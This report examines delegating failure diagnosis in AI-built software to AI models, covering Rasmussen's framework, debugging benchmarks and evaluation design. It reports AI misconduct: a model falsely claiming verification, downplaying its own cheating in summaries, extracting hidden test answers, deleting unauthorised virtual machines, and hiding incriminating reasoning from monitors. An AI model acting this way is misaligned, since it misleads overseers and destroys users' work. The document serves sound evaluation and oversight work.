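# Using AI systems to diagnose failures of AI-built systems

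## What diagnosis involves and what it means to delegate it

In engineering, diagnosis means finding out why a system failed, which programmers call debugging. For most of the history of computing, the people who debugged a program had written it themselves or could ask someone who had. That is changing because AI models now write most of the new code at several of the companies that develop them, including code that helps to build the next models. When a system built from this code fails in a way nobody foresaw, the engineers on call may be reading the code for the first time. They can look for the cause themselves, or they can ask another AI model to find it and then decide whether to believe the answer.

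Delegating diagnosis to an AI system involves a builder, a diagnostician and a checker. The builder is the AI model, or team of models, that wrote most of the system that failed. The diagnostician is the AI model that people ask to find the cause of the failure. The checker is the person, model, program run or proof that tests the diagnosis. One model can fill more than one role, as when a company asks the model that wrote the code to debug it.

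In an invented example, a company runs an app that names garden birds from photographs. Every week, a program trains last week's image model further on new pictures to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are on those pictures. The program also tracks test accuracy, the share of right answers on a fixed set of photographs that the model never trains on. One week, the program runs without crashing, and the loss starts a little high, as it often does with new pictures, then falls as smoothly as usual. But test accuracy drops from 92% to 81%.

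The cause, which nobody at the company knows yet, is in the data loader, the part of the program that reads pictures from disk. An AI model wrote the whole training program, and a few days ago it rewrote the loader to make it faster. A digital picture stores each point as amounts of red, green and blue, in that order. The new loader reverses the order, while the test photographs still pass through an older loader that keeps it. As a result, the model being trained learns to recognise robins with blue breasts but is tested on robins with red ones. Engineers call a fault like this a silent error, because it degrades results without a crash or an error message. It is also the root cause, meaning that the failure would not have happened without it and that repairing it makes the failure go away.

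### Skills, rules and knowledge

A widely used vocabulary for what the engineers might do next comes from nuclear power. Jens Rasmussen, of Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, set it out in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) recounts that he had earlier designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians debug electronic circuits. He observed that automated plants run themselves in normal conditions and need people mainly for situations nobody planned for. He wanted to know how people perform in those situations, and he distinguished three levels of performance.

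Skill-based performance is practised action that runs without conscious attention, such as riding a bicycle. People usually cannot explain how they do it. At the rule-based level, a person responds to a familiar situation by applying a stored rule or procedure, which they can state and may have learnt from experience, a colleague or a manual. Knowledge-based performance begins when no stored rule applies. The person then has to spell out the goal, form a mental model of how the system works inside, and use it to predict the effects of different actions, trying them in thought or in practice until one meets the goal. A single job can draw on all three levels.

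Rasmussen illustrated the difference with a flowmeter on a pipe. An operator who keeps the needle on its set point by hand is working at the level of skill. An operator who sees the needle off its mark while the valve is shut, and so recalibrates the meter, is following a rule. If the needle is still wrong after recalibration, the operator has no rule left to follow and has to reason about pipes and flow, considering, for example, whether there is a leak.

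The needle's position provides the same information in each case, but the operator uses it differently. At the rule-based level, a reading works as what Rasmussen called a sign, a cue that triggers an action. The operator can use signs to choose among existing rules, but not to create a new rule or predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. For that, the operator has to treat the reading as a symbol, a quantity in a model of the system that one can reason with. Rules exist only for situations that somebody has already met or imagined, so except by luck, an operator can deal with an unforeseen failure only at the third level.

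Rasmussen's evidence for how hard the switch is came from the operators of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor core partly melted in 1979. One of them told Congress that he had used the emergency procedure to interpret a gauge, and that the procedure covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. Another described the crew searching several procedures for the right one, which nobody had written.

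In the bird app, training loss and test accuracy are both falling, which is the textbook sign of overfitting, where a model memorises its training pictures and gets worse at new ones. The rule-based response is to stop training sooner. A competent engineer could make that change within minutes and would usually be right to.

In a knowledge-based response, the engineer starts by asking what would have to be true for the two measurements to agree. Both are supposed to reflect how well the model recognises birds, so both sets of pictures must reach the model in the same form. The engineer traces each set from disk to model and finds that they go through different loaders. The model may have memorised its training pictures, or the loaders may deliver pictures differently. To find out which, the engineer runs the training pictures through the test loader. If the model has memorised them, it should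 still name them correctly. If the loaders differ, it should do badly on them too. The model does badly. The engineer then displays one picture of a robin as each loader delivers it, and the robin is blue in one version, which confirms that the loaders differ.

That reasoning ran both downward from a system's purpose, to establish what it should be doing, and upward from physical causes, to explain what it was actually doing. Rasmussen found the same pattern in recordings of people thinking aloud as they diagnosed information-processing systems.

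The third level does not guarantee success. In a University of Glasgow slide on Rasmussen's scheme, Chris Johnson lists the typical errors at the rule-based level as misclassifying the situation or applying the wrong rule, and those at the knowledge-based level as incomplete or incorrect knowledge, and workload. Rasmussen noted that people can hold only a few elements of a problem in mind at a time. They therefore prefer chains of simple steps and seldom go back partway through to develop an alternative.

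He was describing people, so the scheme needs to be applied to AI models with care. Whether a failure is unfamiliar depends on who is looking at it. A model whose training data included hundreds of accounts of swapped colour channels may have something like a rule for the bird app's problem, even if no engineer at the company has seen it before. This is an advantage, but it also means that a correct diagnosis of one fault is weak evidence of how the same model would handle a fault with no precedent. A fluent explanation does not reveal which kind of reasoning produced it.

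### Detecting, locating, explaining, repairing

People often use "debugging" for four tasks that can succeed or fail separately.

Detecting a failure means noticing that something is wrong. In the bird app, the drop in test accuracy revealed the problem. Without a test set, the company would have learnt of it from users. Locating the fault means finding the part of the system that contains it. The engineers could identify the new loader by rerunning the training with each of the week's code changes removed in turn until the drop disappeared. A simple script can do this search without any understanding of pictures. Explaining means giving the chain of steps from fault to symptom: the loader reverses the colours, the model adapts to reversed colours, the test photographs keep their usual colours, and so accuracy falls. A good explanation also accounts for what did not go wrong. Here, the loss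 looked normal because a model can learn reversed colours about as well as real ones. Repairing means changing the system so that the failure stops.

A repair can pass its tests even when the explanation behind it is false. Suppose the company accepts any model that scores at least 90%, and the engineers follow the overfitting rule and stop training early. The model has barely changed from last week's version, so it scores 91% and passes. Everyone now believes overfitting was the problem, but the loader is still swapping colours, so the model will learn the wrong colours for any species added to the training pictures from now on.

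A second repair is based on a better explanation but does more harm. Somebody notices that the two loaders disagree and changes the test loader to match the new one. Loss and accuracy now move together again, and the score returns to 92%. But the app's users send photographs with ordinary colours, so the model works as badly for them as before, and now no measurement shows the problem. The explanation didn't identify which loader was wrong, and comparing the two cannot show this. As Rasmussen put it, an event counts as a fault only relative to an intended state or a normal function, so somebody has to know what the system was for.

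The engineers could also put the old loader back. This removes the root cause, and it may well be the right first step when users are waiting. But if nobody finds out why it worked, the company cannot tell which other models the new loader has damaged, and the next attempt to speed up the loader may bring the fault back.

In all these repairs, the test examines a limited set of outputs, and many different changes to a program can produce the same outputs on that set. An explanation is a claim about the mechanism behind the failure, so it implies predictions about cases outside the test. Someone who commissions a diagnosis therefore has to decide whether they want a repair or an explanation. Automated checks can measure a repair far more easily than an explanation.

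### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the share above 80% in May and in the low single digits before February 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with the code subject to engineers' approval. The evidence for OpenAI is more anecdotal. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported what individual engineers said about their own work.

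Such percentages depend on what one counts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said that AI was writing 90% of the code there. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was true for a minority of teams, and that across the whole company AI wrote closer to 50% of the lines added to the shared codebase. The share is probably lower outside the leading laboratories. In a survey by the software company Sonar, which EconoTimes cites, respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

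For diagnosis, the volume of code matters at least as much as the share. On an average day between July and September 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code as in 2024, Europa Press reported from the same filing. Reading code is faster than writing it, but hardly 45 times faster, so an engineer's approval of a change can no longer imply the line-by-line familiarity that came from typing it. Knowledge-based reasoning depends on that familiarity. Programmers used to acquire a mental model of a system by building it, but when AI builds it, nobody on the staff acquires one unless they set out to.

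### The case for delegating and the case against

The knowledge-based part of diagnosis is locating and explaining a failure that nobody foresaw. The question is whether people can delegate this part to an AI and act on its report without understanding the system well enough to find the answer themselves. A company might delegate only a little, by asking the AI for a list of possible causes. It might instead ask for a full diagnosis that an engineer then tests, or go further and let the AI repair the system and report afterwards.

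One reason to delegate diagnosis is that the alternative is often a tired engineer starting from nothing. A model can read the whole training program in the time a person needs to find the right file, and it has read more widely across programming languages, libraries and old bug reports than any individual. If no one person knows the code, having humans do the diagnosis preserves less than it seems to. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's staff say that coding agents excel at troubleshooting its research infrastructure, and fewer researchers now go to human support teams for help. However, OpenAI is describing its own product, and a fall in requests for help doesn't show how many of the agents' fixes rested on a correct explanation.

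One argument against delegation is that the diagnostician may miss what the builder missed. If the builder took the order of the colours for granted, a model with similar training may overlook the same line for the same reason, which statisticians call correlated errors. The diagnostician may still find the fault, because it has a symptom to work back from and the builder did not. A more serious problem is that people who do not understand the system would struggle to tell whether the diagnosis is right. They can judge it by whether it sounds plausible and whether the patch passes, but the overfitting explanation in the bird app does well on both counts. They can have a second model check the diagnosis, but then they need grounds for trusting that model. Europa Press reported that Anthropic does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive frontier models safely without meaningful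 human supervision or understanding. People can supervise without understanding, as the engineer who approved the early stop did.

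## Judging whether a model can debug unfamiliar machine-learning code

People who cannot follow a model's diagnosis step by step can still check how often the model has been right before. This requires a set of failures with known causes and a rule for grading the model's answers. OpenAI has built such a test from bugs that its own researchers once had to solve.

### OpenAI's test on its own bugs

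OpenAI introduced its Internal Research Debugging Evaluation in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), a report on the new model's test results and risks. The evaluation tests whether a model can find and resolve 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. OpenAI chose debugging partly because bugs waste computing time and slow research. It also expects models to improve at debugging earlier than at other research work, because many bugs require searching through a lot of information but not building new infrastructure.

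In six of the evaluation's tasks, the model has to find a problem without any hint of what to look for. OpenAI's researchers had already found these problems in real experiments, where models behaved in ways nobody intended or training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises and earns a score) were faulty. In the bird app, this would be like giving the model the training program without mentioning that accuracy had dropped. These tasks therefore test detection as well as explanation, and they most closely resemble a silent error that nobody has noticed yet.

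GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 78.05%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card gives the earlier models' scores only in charts, but it reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and that Astra did meaningfully better than Sol. Astra still fell below the threshold that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability in AI self-improvement. AI self-improvement is a category in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to decide when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards.

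The score is more precise than the evidence behind it. It equals 32 correct answers out of 41. (OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether the six special tasks are among the 41 or additional to them, but no whole number out of 47 gives 78.05%, so 41 is almost certainly the number that counted.) One bug more or less would have moved the score by 2.4 percentage points. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, the range of underlying success rates that could plausibly have produced the result:

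(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 32/41 and n = 41, the interval runs from about 63% to 88%. A model that solves about five in eight such bugs in the long run could have got this score by chance, and so could one that solves about seven in eight.

Even that range accounts only for sampling error. Calculating it means assuming that the 41 bugs are a random sample of the bugs one cares about. They cannot be, because OpenAI could include only bugs that its researchers had eventually solved. The test omits faults that people worked around or never noticed.

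OpenAI has since released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In November 2026 it rated Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The new Astra probably debugs better than the old one, but the rating doesn't show how much better, because the category covers more than debugging. For the two previous releases, OpenAI also tested whether models could write fast low-level code for its hardware, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an existing model by further training, and win data-science competitions.

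Comparisons with other companies' models are harder still, because Anthropic and OpenAI mostly run their detailed tests on their own models, a practice the blogger Mowshowitz complains about in *GPT-5.6*. Anthropic also publishes the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplies some of the ratings. The share can rise because people hand over more work, even if the model hasn't improved at diagnosis.

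### What the score leaves open

OpenAI's card does not identify the nine bugs that Astra missed, and what they have in common may matter more than how many there were. If all nine were silent errors in the way data reached a model, Astra would be failing on the faults that most worry a company whose worst failures resemble the bird app's, despite its score of 78%. If the misses were spread across every kind of bug, the score would be a fairer guide.

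The success rate also does not distinguish a wrong answer from an admission that the model cannot find the cause. For example, two models might each explain 78 out of 100 failures correctly. If the first gives a confident but false explanation for the other 22, 78% of its explanations are right. If the second admits that it cannot find the cause in 18 of its remaining 22 cases, it gives only 82 explanations, and 95% of them are right. Someone who cannot check the answers would much prefer the second model, even though the two have the same success rate.

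OpenAI disclosed one case of such overconfidence, which Mowshowitz quotes. GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to claim that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When a user challenged it, Sol found that the script had set the result to the known target. For the same reason, a claim in a diagnosis such as "I reran the training and the problem went away" needs checking.

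The code may have been familiar to Astra, because an OpenAI model may have learned more about OpenAI's libraries, naming habits and typical mistakes than about anyone else's. According to the OpenAI card for GPT-5.6, the training data for these models includes material that OpenAI's users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. This doesn't establish whether the data included the relevant code. If it did, some of the 32 successes may have come from what Rasmussen would have called stored rules. For this reason, an outside company should expect a lower score on its own private code. But OpenAI also picked bugs that had taken experts hours or days, and a typical company's failures may be easier, which would raise the score. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is larger.

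The card also doesn't state who wrote the faulty code or how OpenAI marked the answers, and both matter for AI-built systems. If people wrote most of the code, the results contain no evidence on whether a model overlooks the mistakes that a similar model makes when it builds something. OpenAI summarizes the task as to "find and resolve" bugs, which suggests that the marking depended at least partly on the repair. A repair can pass even when it rests on a false explanation, as the bird app's early stop did.

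### A retired test with impossible problems

Before July 2026, OpenAI used an earlier test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A, also drawn from problems in its own research and engineering. OpenAI retired it after finding that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. Models had scored very low on the test, but those scores may partly reflect the unsolvable problems rather than an inability to debug research code.

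Even a carefully built debugging test can include a problem whose known answer nobody could reach from the material supplied, because the test leaves out information the original team used. The team may have found the answer in a log that has since expired, or by asking a colleague who remembered an undocumented setting.

If a share u of the problems is impossible, a model that solves a share p of the others will score (1 − u) × p. A model that scores 5% on a test where half the problems are impossible has therefore solved 10% of the rest. For it to have solved half of the rest, nine problems in ten would have to be impossible. OpenAI did not say how many were impossible, only that "some problems" were, so the old scores were too low, but the models were probably not strong debuggers.

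The flaw does more harm to comparisons over time. Astra's 78% is far above the old scores, but OpenAI changed the problems as well as the models between those results. Comparing Astra with Sol is safer, since both scores come from the newer test.

### How agents do on the work researchers give them

OpenAI also estimates how often its coding agents succeed at the tasks researchers delegate to them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results, which the company published in November. In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Between the start of August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but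 at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

The 79% is encouraging, but it concerns detection more than diagnosis. An agent that reports an 11-point fall in test accuracy is useful for monitoring, even if others have to find the cause. The 25% counts only successes without intervention, so the remaining three-quarters can include tasks that an agent finished after a person had put it back on track. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents that remainder as failures. In an earlier analysis, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

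The success rate can rise without any change in the agents, because researchers choose what to delegate and learn what agents are good at. OpenAI itself gave this warning about the rise since March. In the earlier analysis, an AI classifier judged whether tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. That is reasonable for ordinary coding, but for diagnosis it could overstate the agents' success. A false explanation with a working patch may look like a success, while failures whose cause nobody could settle drop out of the count. According to The Rundown AI, staff whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

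An outside company cannot run OpenAI's debugging evaluation, because the bugs are in private code. It could instead use tests based on public material, two of which are in OpenAI's own suite. In PostTrainBench Lite, an agent has five hours and one GPU to improve an existing model's score on a benchmark. MLE-Bench Revised consists of 72 machine-learning problems from public competitions. Both involve some debugging, but the agent mostly debugs code it has just written, in order to raise a score it can measure. It does not have to work out what somebody else's system was supposed to do. One finding from PostTrainBench Lite is still relevant to unfamiliar code. OpenAI observed that the GPT-5.6 models often collapsed to a narrow set of strategies, and a model that did this while diagnosing a failure would, for example, keep checking for overfitting when the fault was in the data loader.

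### Testing a candidate on past failures

A company can get better test cases for its own systems from failures that its engineers have already explained. It first has to decide how many to use. The table shows the Wilson interval for a model that gets 80% of the cases right.

| Cases | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 40 | 32 | 65% to 90% |
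| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

Ten cases are enough to expose a hopeless model, but not to tell a mediocre one from an excellent one. Around 40 is a sensible target, if a company has that many failures with well-documented causes. Rare errors take many cases to detect. If a model gives no dangerously wrong advice in 30 cases, its true rate of such advice could still be close to 10%.

Running each case several times is worthwhile because a model may find the cause on one attempt and miss it on the next. However, three attempts at each of 20 bugs still test the model on only 20 bugs. Developers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that is right half the time, independently on each attempt, has a pass@5 of 97%. This measure is useful if a program can pick out the right answer. If an engineer would receive five conflicting explanations and be unable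 to tell which is true, the success rate of a single attempt is a better guide.

Two models should be compared on the same cases. Only the cases where one succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. If there are ten such cases, two equally good models would split them eight to two or more unevenly about one time in nine, and at least nine to one about one time in fifty.

The choice of cases can also bias the result. Engineers remember strange failures, and a test made only of these would reward a model that always proposes an unusual cause. It is safer to use every explained failure from a given period, including those where the obvious explanation, such as overfitting in the bird app's model, was correct.

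OpenAI-Proof Q&A suggests a further precaution. Before the test, an engineer who did not work on the failure should confirm that the material contains enough evidence to find the cause. It is also worth adding a few deliberately incomplete cases, scored separately because the right answer is that the evidence does not identify the cause. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a similar test in which it asked models for impossibly good scores on machine-learning tasks. The OpenAI card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol described some of its own strategies as cheating in its private reasoning, then often played them down or omitted them in its summary for the user.

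#### Keeping the answers hidden

A model can score well on a debugging task by finding the expected answer without diagnosing the bug. METR (2026), an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Mowshowitz quotes METR's descriptions of two tasks. In one, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In the other, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

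Records of past failures contain many such answers. The version history contains the repair, the bug ticket has a comment that names the cause, and the engineers may have added a test afterwards for exactly this fault. The company should therefore rebuild the system as it stood when the failure appeared, remove everything that people wrote later, and cut off internet access. It should keep the marking scheme on a different machine. The task description should contain only what the engineers on call knew at the time, since a prompt that reads "accuracy fell after a change to image loading" already reveals much of the diagnosis.

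The rebuilt copy should also be isolated from live systems. In another incident from OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them and deleted work on three others without asking.

An evaluator can test whether a failure is already familiar to the model by first describing the symptoms without showing any code. If the model names the right cause straight away, it is probably relying on a memorized rule, and the result should be recorded separately. The most informative failures are those that occurred after the model's training data ends and that the company never described in public.

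One of the cybersecurity tests in the GPT-5.6 card uses a marking method that a debugging test could copy. The AI agent has to write a program that triggers a security flaw, without access to the patch, the crash record or the repaired source code. OpenAI then runs the program on the vulnerable version, on a version with only that flaw repaired and on the latest version. The answer counts only if the program triggers the expected failure on the vulnerable version and the other two runs indicate that it has not caused an unrelated crash. A debugging test could ask for a small program that fails on the broken system and passes on the repaired one, along with an explanation. In the bird app, the program might load one photograph through each loader and compare the colours. An engineer who knows the true cause would still have to read the explanation.

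#### What to record besides the success rate

The way a test scores cheating can greatly change the result. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for Sol was about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error, when it discarded them. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. A company should decide how to score cheating attempts before the test, preferably as failures, and report the number of cheating attempts.

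Catching them requires a log of both the model's actions and its reasoning. The UK institute found that monitors given only Sol's actions were much less reliable than those given its reasoning. But reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol had, and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

For each case, the record should include separate marks for locating the fault, explaining it and repairing it. It should also include how confident the model said it was before it learned the result. Comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy shows how often its confident reports are true, which OpenAI's score does not measure. The record should also list the kind of fault, so that evaluators can see whether the model tends to miss particular kinds. Finally, it should include anything people told the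 model to help it, because a hint from an engineer who knows the answer can turn a failure into an apparent success.

Engineers' time matters as much as the model's, because a diagnosis that takes the model ten minutes may save nothing if a person needs two days to verify it. The model's time depends partly on its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before it answers. OpenAI found that higher settings sometimes hurt performance on PostTrainBench Lite because they led models to optimise too narrowly for the test.

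A debugging score applies only to the model version and tools that were tested. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, it did not rerun its self-improvement tests, which include the debugging evaluation, because the new version had performed similarly on several general measures. OpenAI may well have been right, but two versions with similar general ability can still miss different bugs. A company that depends on a model to diagnose failures should rerun its own test cases after each update. It should also keep adding newly solved failures, because old cases lose their value as tests if they end up in a later model's training data.

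## Preparing the evidence and running the investigation

A model's past success rate is an average over investigations that started from different evidence. For each new failure, people still control what evidence they give the model and how they organise its search. A benchmark from the University of Michigan shows how much the evidence matters and where the search tends to go wrong.

### Naming the faulty code

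*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 real failures from 11 distributed systems. These systems run on several machines that must stay in agreement over a network, such as a database with copies on three servers. The problem often starts on a different machine from the one that shows the symptom, and a failure may depend on which of two messages arrived first.

For each failure, the agent receives the incident report, any attached logs, and the code from before the fix. It returns an explanation and a list of the code blocks it identifies as the cause, each with a file, a function and line numbers, but does not write a patch. To make the answer key, three annotators studied the developers' fix and marked the smallest stretches of old code that contained the bug. The typical block is four lines long, and almost half of the bugs involve more than one block.

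Block coverage is the share of the blocks in the answer key that the diagnosis includes. Block precision is the share of the blocks in the diagnosis that are in the answer key. Suppose a diagnosis of the bird app lists the line that reverses the colours, the setting for how long training runs, and the code that shuffles the pictures. Its coverage is 100% because it includes the one faulty block, but its precision is 33% because the other two blocks aren't faulty.

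GPT-6 Astra reached 72.6% coverage and 46.0% precision, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 71.8% and 49.0%. The gap in coverage is much too small to rank the two models, since the 95% interval for Astra alone runs from about 66% to 79%. Astra listed 3.3 blocks per diagnosis on average, of which a reader has to discard about 1.8. Opus listed 2.8, of which about 1.4 have to be discarded. Someone who knows the system can do this in a few minutes, but to someone who doesn't, all the listed blocks look equally suspicious.

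Both models found the right file more often than the right lines (86.1% of files for Astra), so many of their wrong answers were close. An agent could also score low if it understood the failure but blamed a different place where it could have been prevented. To see how often this happens, Jiang and colleagues read 20 diagnoses by the older GPT-5.4 that had scored zero. Four reconstructed the whole failure, and the other 16 were wrong or incomplete.

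### How the evidence governs the result

A stack trace lists the function calls in progress when a program fails. Among failures without a usable stack trace, Jiang and colleagues found that Astra's coverage was 94.8% on the 16 bugs whose reports named the faulty method (a function in the code), and 65.6% on the 42 whose reports mentioned none of the code that caused the failure. A silent error usually produces the second, harder kind of report. The bird app's drop in accuracy, for example, doesn't point to the data loader.

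A stack trace can also mislead the agent. In seven cases, the report did not name the causal code and the trace began in a different component from the fault. GPT-5.2-Codex covered only 14.3% of the blocks in those cases, compared with 44.9% when the report had no trace and did not name the code. Seven bugs are too few to be conclusive, but in these cases the trace gave the agent a precise place to start reading in the wrong component.

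These comparisons are between different bugs. A reporter who named the faulty method may have already half solved the problem, or the bug may have been easy. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving agents the same bugs twice, once with the code and a description of the symptom, and once with an added bundle of one to three short text files. The bundle contained material such as crash output, test results and notes on relevant code, but not the fix, and was typically a few hundred words long.

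On the 31 hardest bugs, the evidence bundle raised the share of repairs that passed a hidden test from 31.0% to 50.0%, averaged over ten models. It turned 72 failed runs into passes and 13 passes into failures. It also cut the text the models processed by almost half, because they spent less time searching. The models were older, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and a current model may gain less. An AI agent wrote the bundles for bugs whose fixes were already public, so a company with an unsolved failure may not choose its evidence as well.

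Accurate evidence can mislead too. In a failure of the Kvrocks database, the bundle correctly reported that disk use had grown past the 512 MB limit set by a test. But the fault was in the code that copies data to other servers, where a thread had become stuck while writing to a network connection. Opus 4.6 found that 512 MB was also the default size limit of one of the database's logs, and it spent 45 of its 205 steps reading the storage code. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the number of causal steps between the observation and the fault, arguing that more steps make an observation more likely to draw the agent to the wrong part of the system.

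### How a search goes wrong

A bug in ZooKeeper, a program that groups of servers use to share small amounts of critical data, shows the process. Each ZooKeeper server holds the data in memory and keeps a snapshot and a log of changes on disk. The servers elect a leader, which needs the support of a majority, called a quorum. To make elections faster, the developers had changed ZooKeeper to keep each server's database in memory during an election.

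The bug, ZooKeeper-2845, begins when the leader, server C, writes a new change to its log. Servers A and B restart before the change reaches them, and they form a new quorum without it. C then rejoins them. C's in-memory database does not yet include the change, so when the servers compare their states, they find nothing to correct. Later C restarts, rebuilds its data from disk and replays the change from its log. It now holds data that A and B lack.

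Jiang and colleagues trace the failure to the method that shuts a server down, which leaves the old database in memory and so allows memory and log to disagree. (An excerpt from their answer key also lists a method in the quorum code, but their account centres on the shutdown method.) Because the incident report repeatedly mentions elections, quorums and synchronisation, agents tended to go straight to the "quorum" directory and search there. Those searches could not find the shutdown method, which is in the directory above, but they found enough real code about elections and synchronisation for agents to build an explanation in which each step sounded right.

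Two attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex diverged over a small choice about what to search for. Both began by searching for the retained database. The unsuccessful attempt then stayed with the code that handled the symptom, which loads and synchronises data, and blamed synchronisation. The successful attempt also searched for "clear" and "shutdown", opened the shutdown method and found the fault. It was in effect looking for the earlier event that had left the server in that state.

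#### Early commitment

Jiang and colleagues call this pattern tunnel vision. To measure it, they checked whether the final diagnosis in each of 124 recorded runs included either of the first two source files that the agent had opened. It did in 98 runs. This isn't always a mistake, because an agent that opens the right file first has no reason to leave it, and 71 of those 98 runs succeeded. The other 27 made up most of the 44 unsuccessful runs. When the diagnosis included neither file, the agent succeeded in only 9 of 26 runs, so recovery from a bad start was possible but uncommon.

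Of these 124 runs, 103 used OpenCode, a harness (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands). The main test paired OpenCode only with two older models, so Astra may recover more often.

#### Diagnoses that change between runs

Each agent attempted every bug three times. Astra's coverage varied by more than 20 percentage points between attempts on 14 of the 120 bugs, and Opus 5.5's varied that much on 19. Poor evidence makes the problem worse. GPT-5.5's coverage was unstable on 12 of the 42 bugs whose reports had no stack trace and didn't name the code that caused the bug, but on only 2 of the 16 whose reports at least contained the method's name.

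The instability comes partly from the exact commands an agent happens to type. In another ZooKeeper failure, one model read the same server logs in two separate attempts. In the first, it searched for messages about elections and blamed network connections. In the second, it searched for errors and exceptions and found the faulty code that receives messages.

#### No sign that the answer is wrong

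In ordinary programming, an agent can run a test, see it fail and keep working. Failures in distributed systems are often hard to reproduce, and the agents in this benchmark had instructions to avoid long-running tests. An agent that blamed synchronisation in ZooKeeper-2845 could therefore finish without seeing any evidence against that diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues also saw agents give up on testing because they were trying to reproduce a whole incident, when a small check of one function might have been enough.

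### Whether a bad diagnosis is worse than none

A wrong diagnosis would be fairly harmless if whoever wrote the repair ignored it. Jiang and colleagues tested this in a small pilot on six bugs for which GPT-5.4 had produced both a good diagnosis and a poor one. A repair agent attempted each bug three times with no diagnosis, three with the poor one and three with the good one.

| Diagnosis supplied | Attempts that edited the faulty block | Average cost per attempt |
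|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 18 (11.1%) | $2.02 |
| Poor | 0 of 18 (0%) | $1.54 |
| Good | 9 of 18 (50.0%) | $1.34 |

The agent cost less to run with the poor diagnosis than with none, but it never edited the right place. It may have accepted the diagnosis and stopped looking further.

Six bugs are too few to show much, though. The finding that a poor diagnosis is worse than none rests on two attempts, which may both involve the same bug. The nine successes with a good diagnosis could come from as few as three bugs. The pilot also counted edits to the faulty block and did not establish whether the repairs worked. It supports the modest claim that a repair agent follows the diagnosis it receives, which is reason enough to check a diagnosis before passing it on.

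### How far the benchmark's results carry

Jiang and colleagues ran the models at medium reasoning effort and mostly in Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal harness in which the model uses basic shell commands. A company could use higher effort and better tools, but neither change is sure to help much. GPT-5.2-Codex had lower coverage in OpenAI's own Codex harness (49.9%) than in the minimal one (59.5%), although its list of suspects was shorter and more precise with Codex. The benchmark does not include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

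The public history of the bugs is a more serious concern, because a model may have read about them in training. Early in the project, a scan found the bug's hidden ID number in 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts. Some agents had then retrieved the later fix from the version history. After the researchers deleted the later history, the number of flagged attempts fell to 4. They also asked GPT-5.4 to diagnose 66 of the bugs without access to the code. It still named 43% of the faulty files, perhaps because it knew how the projects were organised or the reports contained clues. But it named only 21% of the faulty functions, compared with 47% when it could read the code. Memory may have helped, but it can't account for most of the result.

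The researchers also chose bugs with clear, fairly small fixes and left out failures that led to a broad redesign or a configuration change. The systems are established open-source projects, so people probably wrote most of the code. A failure in an AI-built system may have neither a small fix nor a well-written incident report.

### Diagnosing a live service from logs and metrics

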